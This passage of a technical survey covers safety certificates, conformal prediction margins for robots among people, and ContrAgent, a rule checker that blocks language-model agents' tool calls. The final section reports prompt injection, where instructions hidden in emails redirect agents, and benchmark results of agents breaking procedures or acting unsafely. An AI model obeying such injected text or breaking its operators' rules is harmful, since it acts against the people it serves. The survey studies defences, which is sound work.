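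The simpler function d − 0.5 also separates safe distances from unsafe ones, but it isn't a certificate for this robot. If the robot is moving at 1 metre per second when it is 0.5 metres away, no permitted action can stop the function from becoming negative.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) restates a standard theorem that a system with discrete steps is safe exactly when it has a barrier certificate. Finding and checking such a certificate is difficult.

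### Reaching a goal

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system makes progress towards its goal. V is 0 at the goal and positive elsewhere, and it decreases along every run. If it decreases by at least a fixed amount ε at every step outside the goal region, the system reaches the region within V(start)/ε steps. For example, a robot that starts 10 metres from its depot and gets at least 0.5 metres closer at each step arrives within 20 steps.

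It isn't enough for V to fall. A robot whose distance goes from 10 metres to 9, 8.5, 8.25 and so on gets closer at every step but never comes within 8 metres. In continuous time, engineers often require V to fall at a rate proportional to its own value, which makes it shrink exponentially.

A proposed Lyapunov function is easier to refute than the liveness property it is meant to prove, because a checker only has to find one state where the function doesn't decrease fast enough.

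### When the steps are random

If the steps are random, the certificate can be a supermartingale M, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Large values of M indicate danger, the reverse of the convention for B. If M is never negative, starts at 1 and is at least 100 on every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%.

To see why, suppose we freeze each run when it first becomes unsafe. The expected value of M remains at most 1. Let p be the probability that the system has become unsafe by a given step. The unsafe runs contribute at least 100p to the expected value, so 100p ≤ 1 and p is at most 0.01. The bound is the same for every step, so it also holds for infinite runs.

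Suppose a robot drives beside a canal, starting two cells from the edge. At each step it slips one cell towards the water with probability 1/11 and otherwise moves one cell away. Let M = 10^(2−k) when the robot is k cells from the edge. M starts at 1 and is 100 at the edge. Each step multiplies it by 10 with probability 1/11 and by 1/10 with probability 10/11, so its expected value stays the same:

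(1/11) × 10 + (10/11) × (1/10) = 1.

The robot therefore falls in with probability at most 1%, and here the bound is exact.

Now suppose a wall five cells from the edge stops the robot from moving further away. At the wall, M stays the same with probability 10/11 and otherwise grows tenfold, so on average it rises by a factor of 20/11. The check fails only at this position, and it is right to fail because the robot will eventually fall into the canal with probability 1.

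Supermartingales can also prove progress. If M falls on average by at least ε at every step outside the goal region, the system reaches the goal with probability 1, after at most M(start)/ε steps on average.

### Training and checking in a loop

Nobody knows a formula such as d − 0.5 − v²/2 for most robots, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. The training loss adds up the amounts by which the conditions fail at sampled states. The rest is a counterexample loop like the one that found the pump rule:

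1. Train the controller and the certificate until the loss is close to zero.
2. Have a checker search the whole state space for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the checker finds one, add it to the training data and return to step 1.
4. If the checker proves that there is none, stop.

In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) start with 30,000 pairs of states, add 20 slightly altered copies of each counterexample, and allow up to 100 rounds.

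A low loss does not prove that the conditions hold throughout the state space, so the check must still pass. Suppose the conditions fail on one hundred-thousandth of the state space. The probability that 30,000 random samples all miss this region is 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. The loss can then be exactly zero, and the controller may still steer into the region. More thorough testing cannot rule out violations either. Manganaris and colleagues describe falsification, a deliberate search for violations, as effective at finding bugs but unable to give a guarantee.

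The loop can fail because the checker runs out of time before it either verifies the certificate or finds a counterexample. Counterexamples may also keep appearing, because correcting the network at some states changes its output at others. Training may also produce a controller that is too cautious to be useful, such as one that avoids collisions by hardly moving the robot, or a certificate that covers only a small part of the safe states.

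When the loop fails, the engineer can't tell whether the specification is unrealizable, the network is too small or the training was poor.

### How far exact checking scales

A solver can check a certificate's conditions using the network's exact formula, but this becomes slow as networks grow. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, November 2025) replaces the exact formula with linear bounds above and below it.

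For example, suppose a checker has to prove that max(0, x) − x/2 is never negative for x between −1 and 1. Over the whole interval, the best constant lower bound for max(0, x) is 0, which gives −x/2 as a lower bound for the function. That bound is −0.5 at x = 1, so it is too weak to prove the claim. The checker then splits the interval at 0. The function equals −x/2 on the left half and x/2 on the right half. Neither is negative there, so the proof is complete.

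Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and compute bounds on the network, its slope and the system's motion in each region. A region passes if even the pessimistic bound satisfies the conditions. If even the optimistic bound violates them, the checker has found a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the region along its longest edge and checks the pieces.

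They tested the method on systems with two to four dimensions, using a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card, and compared it with the solver dReal.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
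| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

All six certificates passed. The times for networks with two layers of 64 neurons range from under two seconds to 36 minutes, so network size alone doesn't determine the difficulty. The system and the shape of the certificate also matter, because the checker must split most finely where a condition only just holds.

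In 2026, Alavi and colleagues certified systems with thousands of dimensions, but only monotone ones, in which raising any variable now never lowers any variable later. Some traffic models are monotone because adding cars to one stretch of road never leads to fewer cars elsewhere. The unsafe states must also be those where something is too high, so that raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe.

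Under these conditions, checking a few corners can cover infinitely many states. Alavi and colleagues divide the state space into boxes and use a network whose output never falls when its inputs rise. Here, low values are safe. In each box, the corner where every variable is highest leads to the highest next state. If the certificate is below its limit there, it is below the limit for every state in the box. The loss measures violations only at corners, so in this case a loss of exactly zero is a proof, although training may never reach zero.

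The largest example, a network of oscillators with 13,659 states modelled on a power grid, took 787 seconds. A traffic network with 1,000 states took 542 seconds, and a biological model of the same size took almost four hours. Fossil 2.0, a tool that uses a counterexample loop, took 47.5 seconds on a population model with two dimensions. It didn't converge within 12 hours with three or more dimensions, while the new method took about ten seconds with 100.

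The number of boxes can still be large. A traffic example with only two dimensions failed with four boxes and needed 103,000. Alavi and colleagues reduce this number by considering several steps together. They require the next value to be low only after K low values in a row, rather than after every low value. The large traffic example used K = 50,000 and 151,001 queries to a simulator. The proof depends on the simulator's accuracy because the method doesn't use the equations of motion.

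Many robotics problems fall outside this class. A robot can pass an obstacle on either side, so its unsafe positions lie in the middle of the range rather than at the top. Similarly, the tank's level can be too low as well as too high. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can become part of a larger monotone one, but their benchmarks were all monotone already.

### Checking while the system runs

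A run visits only a small part of the state space, so a full check covers many states that the system never reaches. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate during operation. At each step, their monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a chosen time. It then looks for violations in that region and triggers a fail-safe if it finds any.

The monitor was tested on a satellite approaching another satellite, a system with six dimensions. Four certificates were checked in advance with SEEV, an existing tool. Checking took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four layers of eight neurons. SEEV didn't finish within two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. It took six seconds to find that the fourth certificate, with 16 layers of 16 neurons, was invalid.

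The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, while the controller acted every 100 milliseconds. The monitor is fast because the certificate uses ReLU neurons, which output either zero or their input. These neurons divide the state space into pieces on which the network is linear, so checking one piece means solving a small set of linear inequalities.

For the invalid certificate, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 40-step lookahead and in 181 with a 200-step lookahead. A warning means the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, not that an accident would have happened. The other 142 runs passed even with the longer lookahead, so a faulty certificate can still be good enough for part of the state space.

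The monitor requires a model of the satellite and limits on its thrust, but no details of how the controller works. Its guarantee also covers only the lookahead period. If the satellite is already close to the boundary of the certified region, the fail-safe may act too late. A full check in advance would reveal this problem before launch.

### One certificate for any number of robots

A single certificate over the joint state of a group of robots soon becomes too large to train or check as the group grows. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) uses one function h that every robot applies to its own surroundings. The inputs to h are the robot's state, the states of its nearest neighbours and the obstacles detected by the robot's laser scanner. Only a limited number of robots can fit near one another while keeping a safe distance, so the number of relevant neighbours has a fixed maximum.

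This graph control barrier function must satisfy the barrier condition for every robot. A neighbour's influence must also fade to zero at the edge of the sensing range, or h could jump from positive to negative when a robot came into view. Zhang and colleagues prove that one valid function of this kind guarantees safety for any number of robots. The change in one robot's h also depends on what its neighbours do, so every robot has to follow the scheme, as with the contracts in the previous section.

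The theorem assumes a valid certificate, but training produces only a candidate. Zhang and colleagues trained their candidate with 8 robots and tested it in simulations with more than 1,000 and on a swarm of small drones. According to Zhou and colleagues, the approach lacks formal verification. Zhang and colleagues also observed that the influence of distant neighbours fades in the trained network, but they did not enforce this during training.

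Their experiments also show how training can make controllers too cautious. An earlier version of the method rewarded the controller both for avoiding collisions and for imitating a simple controller that headed straight for the goal. These aims conflict near obstacles, so the trained controller was either too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on how the aims were weighted. In the new version, the controller imitates the safe action closest to the simple controller's choice. The success rate rose from about 20% to over 95% in crowded two-dimensional environments, and from under 10% to over 55% for robots with complex dynamics.

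### Certificates that fit together

Zhou and colleagues give each agent its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ and barrier function hᵢ, and check one agent at a time. The condition on progress allows agents to disturb their neighbours to a limited extent. For two robots it could be

dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

Either robot may move further from its goal because of the other, but adding the two lines shows that V₁ + V₂ shrinks at a rate of at least V₁ + V₂, so both robots approach their goals. If each robot disturbed the other three times as strongly, the same sum could grow. In general, every eigenvalue of the matrix of these coefficients must have a negative real part.

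The safety condition is dhᵢ/dt ≥ Σⱼ μᵢⱼhⱼ, where the coefficients for the other agents are never negative. If hᵢ drops to 0 while the other values are still non-negative, the right-hand side is at least 0, so hᵢ can't fall further. The agents can therefore rely on one another without circular reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues ran the counterexample loop on lines of vehicles, using the verifier Marabou. Training and checking took about 37 minutes for three following vehicles and two hours for six. With 30 and 300 vehicles, the loop timed out. The proofs for three and six assume that the learned model of the vehicles' motion is never off by more than the largest error measured on a grid of states, but the error could be larger between the grid points. The certified controller followed the desired speed slightly less closely than the original, with an average error of 0.429 instead of 0.384.

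Zhou and colleagues extend the controller and certificates from the line of three to 30 and 300 vehicles without checking them again. They justify this with a theorem about systems with the same structure. As stated, the theorem requires each vehicle in the new system to have its own counterpart in the verified one. This is impossible when the new system is larger, so the theorem doesn't cover this reuse.

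The gap matters because stability can depend on the number of agents. Suppose robots stand in a line, and the condition for each is

dVᵢ/dt ≤ −2Vᵢ + 1.2Vᵢ₋₁ + 1.2Vᵢ₊₁,

with the missing neighbour left out at each end. The largest eigenvalue is about −0.30 for three robots and −0.06 for four, but +0.08 for five. Every robot in the longer line meets the same local condition, yet the proof stops working at five. This can't happen if each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead, because the eigenvalues are then simply the coefficients −2. A larger line might therefore be safe to certify this way, but that needs a theorem about its particular structure.

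### Replacing the network with a readable program

Engineers can also make checking easier by replacing the trained network with a short program. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. VIPER repeatedly runs the current tree, looks up the network's action in the states the tree has reached, and fits a new tree. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. One of their trees provably never lost a simplified game of Pong, and another provably kept a pole balanced on a cart. Both did as well as the original networks.

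A small tree can't always match a network. Suppose a tree for robot 1 can test only whether a speed or a distance is above a threshold. The exact rule is to brake fully at a distance of 0.5 + v²/2 metres, where v is the speed in metres per second. A tree with two cases could brake at 0.625 metres for speeds up to 0.5 metres per second, and at 1 metre for speeds above that, up to 1 metre per second. Checking this tree takes two short calculations, but at 0.6 metres per second the robot brakes 0.32 metres earlier than necessary. Adding cases would reduce this loss but make the tree take longer to check.

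Abhinav Verma and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2018 with programs that drove a simulated racing car. The programs drove more smoothly than a neural network and handled unfamiliar tracks better, but their laps were slower. In 2019, He Zhu and colleagues avoided much of the loss in performance by keeping the network as the main controller. They synthesised a simple program together with a certificate, and used the program to shield the network.

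In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), Amirhossein Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined experiments in which programs had handled new situations better than networks. After simple changes to their training, the networks did equally well. Ease of checking is therefore a firmer reason to prefer a program than better generalization.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a language model writes an agent's policy as readable source code and revises it in response to the other agents' code. The feedback comes from rewards and unit tests, so a checker would still have to prove the programs safe.

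## Statistical guarantees for agents that cannot be modelled

An engineer needs equations of motion, or at least a trustworthy simulator, to check a certificate. Robot 1's engineer has neither for the people who walk over the crossing, only recordings of how people walked in the past and a neural network that predicts where a person will be over the next ten seconds. Conformal prediction uses such recordings to calculate a margin of error for the network's predictions that holds with a chosen probability. It assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones, but nothing else about how people behave or how the network works.

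### A margin from 99 runs

Suppose the engineer accepts a failure rate of 5%. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network and freeze it.
2. Record 99 further runs that played no part in the training. These are the calibration runs.
3. Give each run a score, here the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position during the ten seconds.
4. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the margin C.
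5. In a new run, plan a path that keeps the required distance plus C from the predicted positions.

If C is 0.8 metres and robot 1 must stay at least 0.5 metres from the person, it plans to stay at least 1.3 metres from the person's predicted position. As long as the prediction is off by at most 0.8 metres, the real distance is at least 0.5 metres.

The proof is short. The new run and the 99 calibration runs make 100 runs in total. If they are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is therefore among the 95 smallest with probability 95%. For K runs and a failure rate δ, Lindemann and colleagues give the rank as

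p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The rank can't exceed K, so the engineer needs K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ runs. For δ = 5%, that is 19 runs, and the margin is then the largest of the 19 scores. With 18 runs, the formula asks for the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, and no finite margin carries the guarantee.

A poor network doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it makes the margin larger, and robot 1 may then find no path across.

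### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is an average over the new run and the draw of the calibration runs. An engineer calibrates only once and may draw 99 runs with unusually low scores. If the scores vary continuously, the true coverage of the 95th smallest score follows a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5. The margin then has a 44% chance of covering less than 95% of future runs, and a 2.5% chance of covering less than 90%.

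A stronger guarantee is that, with 95% confidence over the calibration runs, the margin covers at least 95% of new runs. To obtain it, the engineer takes the 98th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 95th. The minimum number of calibration runs also rises from 19 to 59.

Neither version holds separately for each kind of situation. If 4% of runs take place in fog and the network fails in every one of them, the 95% guarantee can still be true. The guarantee also covers only the ten seconds that the engineer scored. Over 20 independent crossings, the chance that all the predictions stay within the margin may be as low as 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. To cover a whole shift, the engineer has to record whole shifts and score each by its largest error. As with learning from samples, this method cannot guarantee a requirement without a deadline, such as "never collide".

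A worst-case proof has none of these gaps, but it needs a limit on what people can do. If nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, a person can be anywhere within 6 metres after three seconds. Robot 1 would then have to plan to be at least 6.5 metres from where it last saw the person, and on a busy crossing it would hardly ever move. The conformal margin of 0.8 metres lets it cross, but with a 5% chance that the prediction is off by more. Such an error need not cause a collision, but the guarantee no longer rules one out.

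### Margins for several agents

Suppose robot 1 has to avoid ten people at once, and all ten predictions should hold together with probability 95%. If each person gets a separate margin, the engineer can add up the failure probabilities, as with the team's subtasks earlier. By this union bound, each margin may fail with probability 0.5%, which requires at least 199 runs. Using a separate margin for each person at each of 20 time steps requires many more.

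| Margins for ten people over 20 steps | Failure rate per margin | Calibration runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| One joint score | 5% | 19 |
| One per person | 0.5% | 199 |
| One per person and step | 0.025% | 3,999 |

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Signal temporal logic control synthesis among uncontrollable dynamic agents with conformal prediction*, use a joint score to avoid this growth. For each run, they divide every prediction error by a typical size σ for that agent and time step, and keep only the largest result:

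R = max over agents i and steps τ of ‖actual position − predicted position‖ / σ(τ, i).

Each agent's error is divided by σ, the largest error for that agent in the training data. Without this scaling, the least predictable agent would determine every agent's margin. If σ is 4 metres for a cyclist and 0.5 metres for a pedestrian, a joint threshold of 0.9 gives them margins of 3.6 and 0.45 metres.

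### Temporal logic among agents that do not react

Yu and colleagues combine these margins with STL, a temporal logic for real-valued signals. Their controller searches for a plan that satisfies the formula for every position the other agents could take within the margins. They tested it with a target of 85% and 500 calibration runs.

In one test, the controller heated a hall while people freely adjusted the temperature in two meeting rooms. The hall had four minutes to come within 5°C of both rooms and then had to stay in that range for an hour. With a plan fixed at the start, the controller met this requirement in 95.5% of 1,000 test runs. When it replanned every two minutes, it succeeded in 98.7% of the 999 runs for which it found an initial plan. In the other test, a robot had to closely follow a leader it didn't control, avoid obstacles and reach a final region. The robot succeeded in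 all 1,000 runs, with and without replanning.

The rates exceed 85% because the plan allows for the worst position within every margin, and the other agents are seldom in that position. When the controller of the hall maximised the STL robustness value to increase safety, instead of saving energy, the average value rose from 0.15 to 2.92 for plans fixed at the start. But the controller found a plan in only 927 of 1,000 runs, and the success rates exclude the runs without one.

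Yu and colleagues assume that the other agents' behaviour doesn't depend on the controller. This is true of a leader that ignores its follower, and they consider it reasonable for a car driving cautiously among pedestrians.

### When the margin changes the behaviour

Suppose the engineer recorded the 99 runs while robot 1 drove without a margin, and most people waited for it to pass. With the margin, the robot stays further back. People notice and walk in front of it, which the network doesn't predict. The new runs no longer resemble the calibration runs, so the new score is no longer equally likely to have each rank. Neighbours that learn cause the same difficulty, but people can cause it just by reacting to the robot, without learning anything.

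Recording new runs with the margin in place doesn't fix this, because the new scores give a new margin, which changes the robot's behaviour again. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025).

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured the effect in simulations with two and three vehicles. Only one vehicle used a margin in the two-vehicle simulations, while all three did in the three-vehicle simulations. The iterative methods in the table recalibrate repeatedly, each time using runs recorded under the latest margin. A run counts as a success if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without any collisions.

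| Vehicles and target | Method | Predictions outside the margin | Runs with a collision | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, at most 15% outside | no margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 2 | calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | iterative | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | iterative, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3, at most 10% outside | no margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| 3 | calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
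| 3 | iterative | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | iterative, with retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

The margin from a single calibration was far too large with two vehicles, which led to deadlocks, and much too small with three. The table's figures are for individual predictions, but the conformal guarantee applies to whole runs, so the share of runs with at least one prediction outside the margin may be higher.

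### Recalibrating in rounds

Whether repeated calibration converges depends on how strongly the other agents react. Suppose robot 1 needs a margin of 0.7 + 0.3r metres when it uses a margin of r metres. The two are equal at r = 1. If the robot starts with no margin, simple recalibration approaches 1 metre from below, so the margin is too small in every round. If the needed margin instead grew by 1.2 metres for every extra metre used, recalibration would never converge, and the robot would eventually stop crossing. Binny and Dixit prove convergence when this growth factor is below 1, but their theorem gives the desired coverage only in the limit. In their test with three vehicles, the margins of the iterative method without retraining seemed to settle after four rounds but began to change again in later rounds.

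Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want the guarantee to hold in every round. They begin with a margin that is certainly large enough and shrink it carefully. Let rⱼ be the margin in round j, qⱼ the margin that the scores from that round call for, and κ an upper limit on how much the needed margin can change per metre of change in the margin used. The next margin has to satisfy

rⱼ₊₁ ≥ qⱼ + κ |rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ|.

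The last term accounts for the reaction to the change itself. If qⱼ is below rⱼ, the smallest solution is (qⱼ + κrⱼ)/(1 + κ). The example below uses κ = 0.3 and a first margin of 3 metres, and ignores sampling error.

| Round | Simple recalibration: used | Needed | Careful shrinking: used | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0.70 m | 3.00 m | 1.60 m |
| 2 | 0.70 m | 0.91 m | 1.92 m | 1.28 m |
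| 3 | 0.91 m | 0.97 m | 1.43 m | 1.13 m |
| 4 | 0.97 m | 0.99 m | 1.20 m | 1.06 m |

The limit κ brings back some of the modelling that conformal prediction was supposed to avoid, because setting it requires knowing how sharply people can respond to a change in the robot's path. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow κ to be estimated from data, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

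They tested the method with a simulated car and pedestrian, using a coverage target of 90% and 1,000 runs per round. The margin settled near 0.78 metres, and coverage stayed at the target. A single calibration gave a margin of about 0.54 metres, and the pedestrian left the predicted region in almost every run. With simple recalibration, coverage was also near zero in the early rounds but recovered later. The test was severe because they deliberately used a predictor that ignored the pedestrian's reaction to the car.

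In a second test, one drone flew among five others that it didn't control. The margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1, with coverage above 90%. No method caused a collision, not even calibrating only once, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compute a 90% margin for each of the five drones and use the largest. By the union bound, this guarantees only 50% coverage for all five at once, while a joint score would have guaranteed 90%.

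### Adaptive and robust margins

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the margin during operation. When a prediction's error exceeds the margin, the algorithm lowers the failure rate it uses to compute the next margin, for instance by 0.95 percentage points. Otherwise it raises the rate by 0.05 points. These changes balance when one prediction in 20 fails, whatever the other agents do. The algorithm needs feedback after each step on whether the prediction was right. Its guarantee is an average over time, so the failures can all occur within the same dangerous minute.

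Robust versions assume a limit on the shift instead. If no event's probability rises by more than 3 percentage points after deployment, the engineer can calibrate for a failure rate of 2% and guarantee a rate of at most 5%. Calibrating for 2% takes at least 49 runs, compared with 19 for 5%. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust conformal prediction to planning among uncontrolled agents, where the shift may come from denser traffic, poor visibility or different social norms. The calibration runs can't confirm the limit, because it concerns conditions nobody has recorded yet.

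The predictor can also take the controlled system into account. *SPARC* (2024) makes and calibrates predictions over the joint state of the controlled system and the other agents. A network that receives robot 1's state can learn that people step out when the robot slows down. But the calibration runs still come from a particular controller, and a new controller may lead to joint states that are rare in those runs.

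### Teams that share a margin

Cooperating robots also react to one another's margins, and their errors within a mission depend on each other. Six drones that carry a load together for 500 missions therefore provide 500 independent data points per margin, not 3,000. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, reduce each mission to one score for each class of robot, such as ground robots or drones. If four out of five robots must stay within the margin, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five individual scores. For example, if those are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 2.0, the mission's score is 0.6.

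The robots compute these scores and the resulting margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer. They update the margins in rounds, again with a limit κ on the reaction. If no permitted margin satisfies the inequality, they return to the initial, cautious margin.

| Task | Robots | Target for each class | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a load | 3 light and 3 heavy drones | 90% | 99.9% and 96.1% |
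| Driving and flying in formation | 4 teams of 3 ground robots and 3 drones | 90% | above 90% in both classes |
| Tracking a moving target | 4 teams of 5 ground robots and 5 drones | 90% | above 90% in both classes |

All three tasks were simulations. In the formation task, coverage fell below the target and more robots collided when Cherenson and Panagou set κ to zero. In the drone task, coverage also fell below the target after the fifth round when each robot calibrated its margin alone.

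For the load, they derived κ from known limits on the drones and their errors. For the other two tasks, they chose values between 1.6 and 11.6 without deriving them, so the theorem covers these tasks only if the values are high enough. But high values slow the method down. With κ = 9.4, a margin can move in each round at most about a tenth of the way towards the value indicated by the scores.

The target applies to each class separately, so the guarantee for both classes at once is only 80%. In the tracking task, one robot in five may exceed its margin even in a successful mission, so the guarantee for a single robot picked at random is 0.9 × 4/5 = 72%.

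### Scenario optimisation and PAC-Bayes bounds

Two other families of bounds also generalise from sampled runs to new ones. Both assume the new runs come from the same distribution, so interaction undermines them in the same way.

In scenario optimisation, the engineer looks for the best design that meets the requirement in all the sampled runs, except for any the engineer chooses to discard. A theorem then bounds the probability that the design fails in a new run. If the margin is the only design variable, the result is the same as in conformal prediction. For example, discarding the four largest of 99 scores leaves the 95th smallest as the margin. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) describes choosing a conformal margin as a scenario problem with one variable and discarded constraints. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*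 (2026) proves that both methods predict the same set of reachable states when their parameters match.

Scenario optimisation can also set several variables from the same runs, such as the margin, the speed and the braking point, whereas the usual form of conformal prediction requires the predictor and the score to be fixed before calibration. Setting more variables takes more runs. If the constraints are convex and no runs are discarded, the average failure probability after N runs is at most d/(N + 1), where d is the number of variables. Keeping this bound at 5% therefore takes 59 runs for three variables, compared with 19 for one.

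PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a policy that training has produced from the sampled runs themselves, so no separate calibration runs are necessary. The engineer first fixes a probability distribution P over policies, and training then turns it into another distribution, Q. In a common form of the bound, with confidence 1 − β,

failure rate in new runs ≤ failure rate in training + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/β)) / 2N ),

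where KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved the distribution. Both failure rates are averages over policies drawn from Q. For N = 1,000 runs, KL = 5 and β = 5%, the square root is about 0.08, so a policy distribution that failed in 2% of the training runs fails in at most about 10% of new ones. A large network that has moved far from P can have a KL term in the thousands, and the bound is then above 1 and guarantees nothing.

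## Applying synthesis to language-model agents

No known method can synthesise a large language model from a formal specification. The model has billions of parameters, produces free text, and is used for tasks where nobody can write a formula that defines a good result. Engineers can still obtain guarantees for two smaller objects, a checker that blocks some of the model's actions and a program that the model writes together with a proof.

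A language-model agent repeatedly reads text, requests an action through a tool, such as a database query or a payment, and reads the result. Each request, or tool call, names a tool and its arguments in a fixed format, so a formula can refer to tool calls, although it can't refer to the model's reasons for making them.

### A checker for tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a checker called ContrAgent. It records a session as a trace with one position per action. At each position, it evaluates a fixed set of tests, which serve as the atomic propositions. Some tests check whether the agent called a given tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or whether the caller holds a permission. Others compare a number, such as the amount of a payment or the number of calls so far, with a limit. The tests don't use a language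 model, so the same trace always gives the same result.

A contract consists of an assumption A about the environment, such as tool results and permissions, and a guarantee G that the agent must give. Both are formulas in finite-trace LTL, and each corresponds to a finite automaton. During a session, a contract has one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Idle | No continuation of the trace can satisfy A, so the agent no longer owes anything |
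| Fail | Some continuation can still satisfy A, but none can satisfy G |
| Active | Neither A nor G has failed for good |

ContrAgent lets a call through only if every contract stays active. At the end of the session, an active contract becomes a failure if the trace satisfies A but not G.

In the main example, an agent handles refunds. Somebody must approve a refund before the agent issues it, and no refund may exceed $42. With an assumption that is always true, the guarantee is

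(¬refund U approve) ∧ G (refund → amount ≤ 42).

Its automaton needs three states: "waiting" before the approval, "approved" after it, and "broken".

| State | Proposed call | Next state | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | refund of $30 | broken | block |
| waiting | approve | approved | allow |
| approved | refund of $50 | broken | block |
| approved | refund of $42 | approved | allow |

When ContrAgent blocks a call, it deletes the call from the trace, so the automaton stays in its previous state. It then sends the agent a message naming the contract the call would have violated and, where possible, the step to take first.

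The formula has some consequences that its author may not want. A session without an approval ends in failure even if the agent refunds nothing. Using "weak until" would avoid this. The limit applies to each call, so an agent that can't refund $50 at once may still refund $25 twice. A test on the number of refunds would prevent that. The formula also allows a refund of $42 to the wrong person's account, unless the engineer adds a test that compares the accounts.

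Blocking can enforce only safety properties. If the agent must send a confirmation after each refund, ContrAgent can remind it before the session ends and record a failure if no confirmation follows, but it can't make the model send one.

ContrAgent also looks ahead less than shields computed by solving a game. It blocks a call only when no continuation could satisfy the contract. In the tank example, such a checker would let the controller pump at level 3 because the users might draw a unit and keep the level in range, but the tank would overflow if they drew nothing. The method therefore suits rules that the agent can keep through its own actions, such as the refund rule.

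### Results on four benchmarks

SOPBench tests whether agents in seven customer-service settings, such as a bank and a library, follow written procedures. Xiao and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and compared four conditions:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
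| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Under ContrAgent, the agent completed 68% of permitted tasks, down from 90% with the stronger model, because completing tasks depends on the model's ability.

When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from many models, the contracts caught about 75%. Correcting the most influential test raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute the remaining quarter to rules that the contracts left out. The 98% therefore doesn't mean that the contracts covered nearly every rule.

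The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other text that the agent reads. ContrAgent blocked actions whose target came from such text and wasn't among the task's legitimate targets. Over recorded runs of 22 models, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment wouldn't have. Contracts derived from the recorded attacks reduced the share to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested them on the same attacks.

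ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, a collection of 571 records of agents' behaviour, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Its F₁ score, which combines these two measures, was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people.

τ²-bench normally scores customer-service agents by the final state of a database. Claude 3.7 reached the right state in all four of four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the setting. It didn't complete a single task four times without also breaking a procedural rule. Most violations concerned one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the rates were 59%, 26% and 19% in the three settings.

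### Beyond the checker's view

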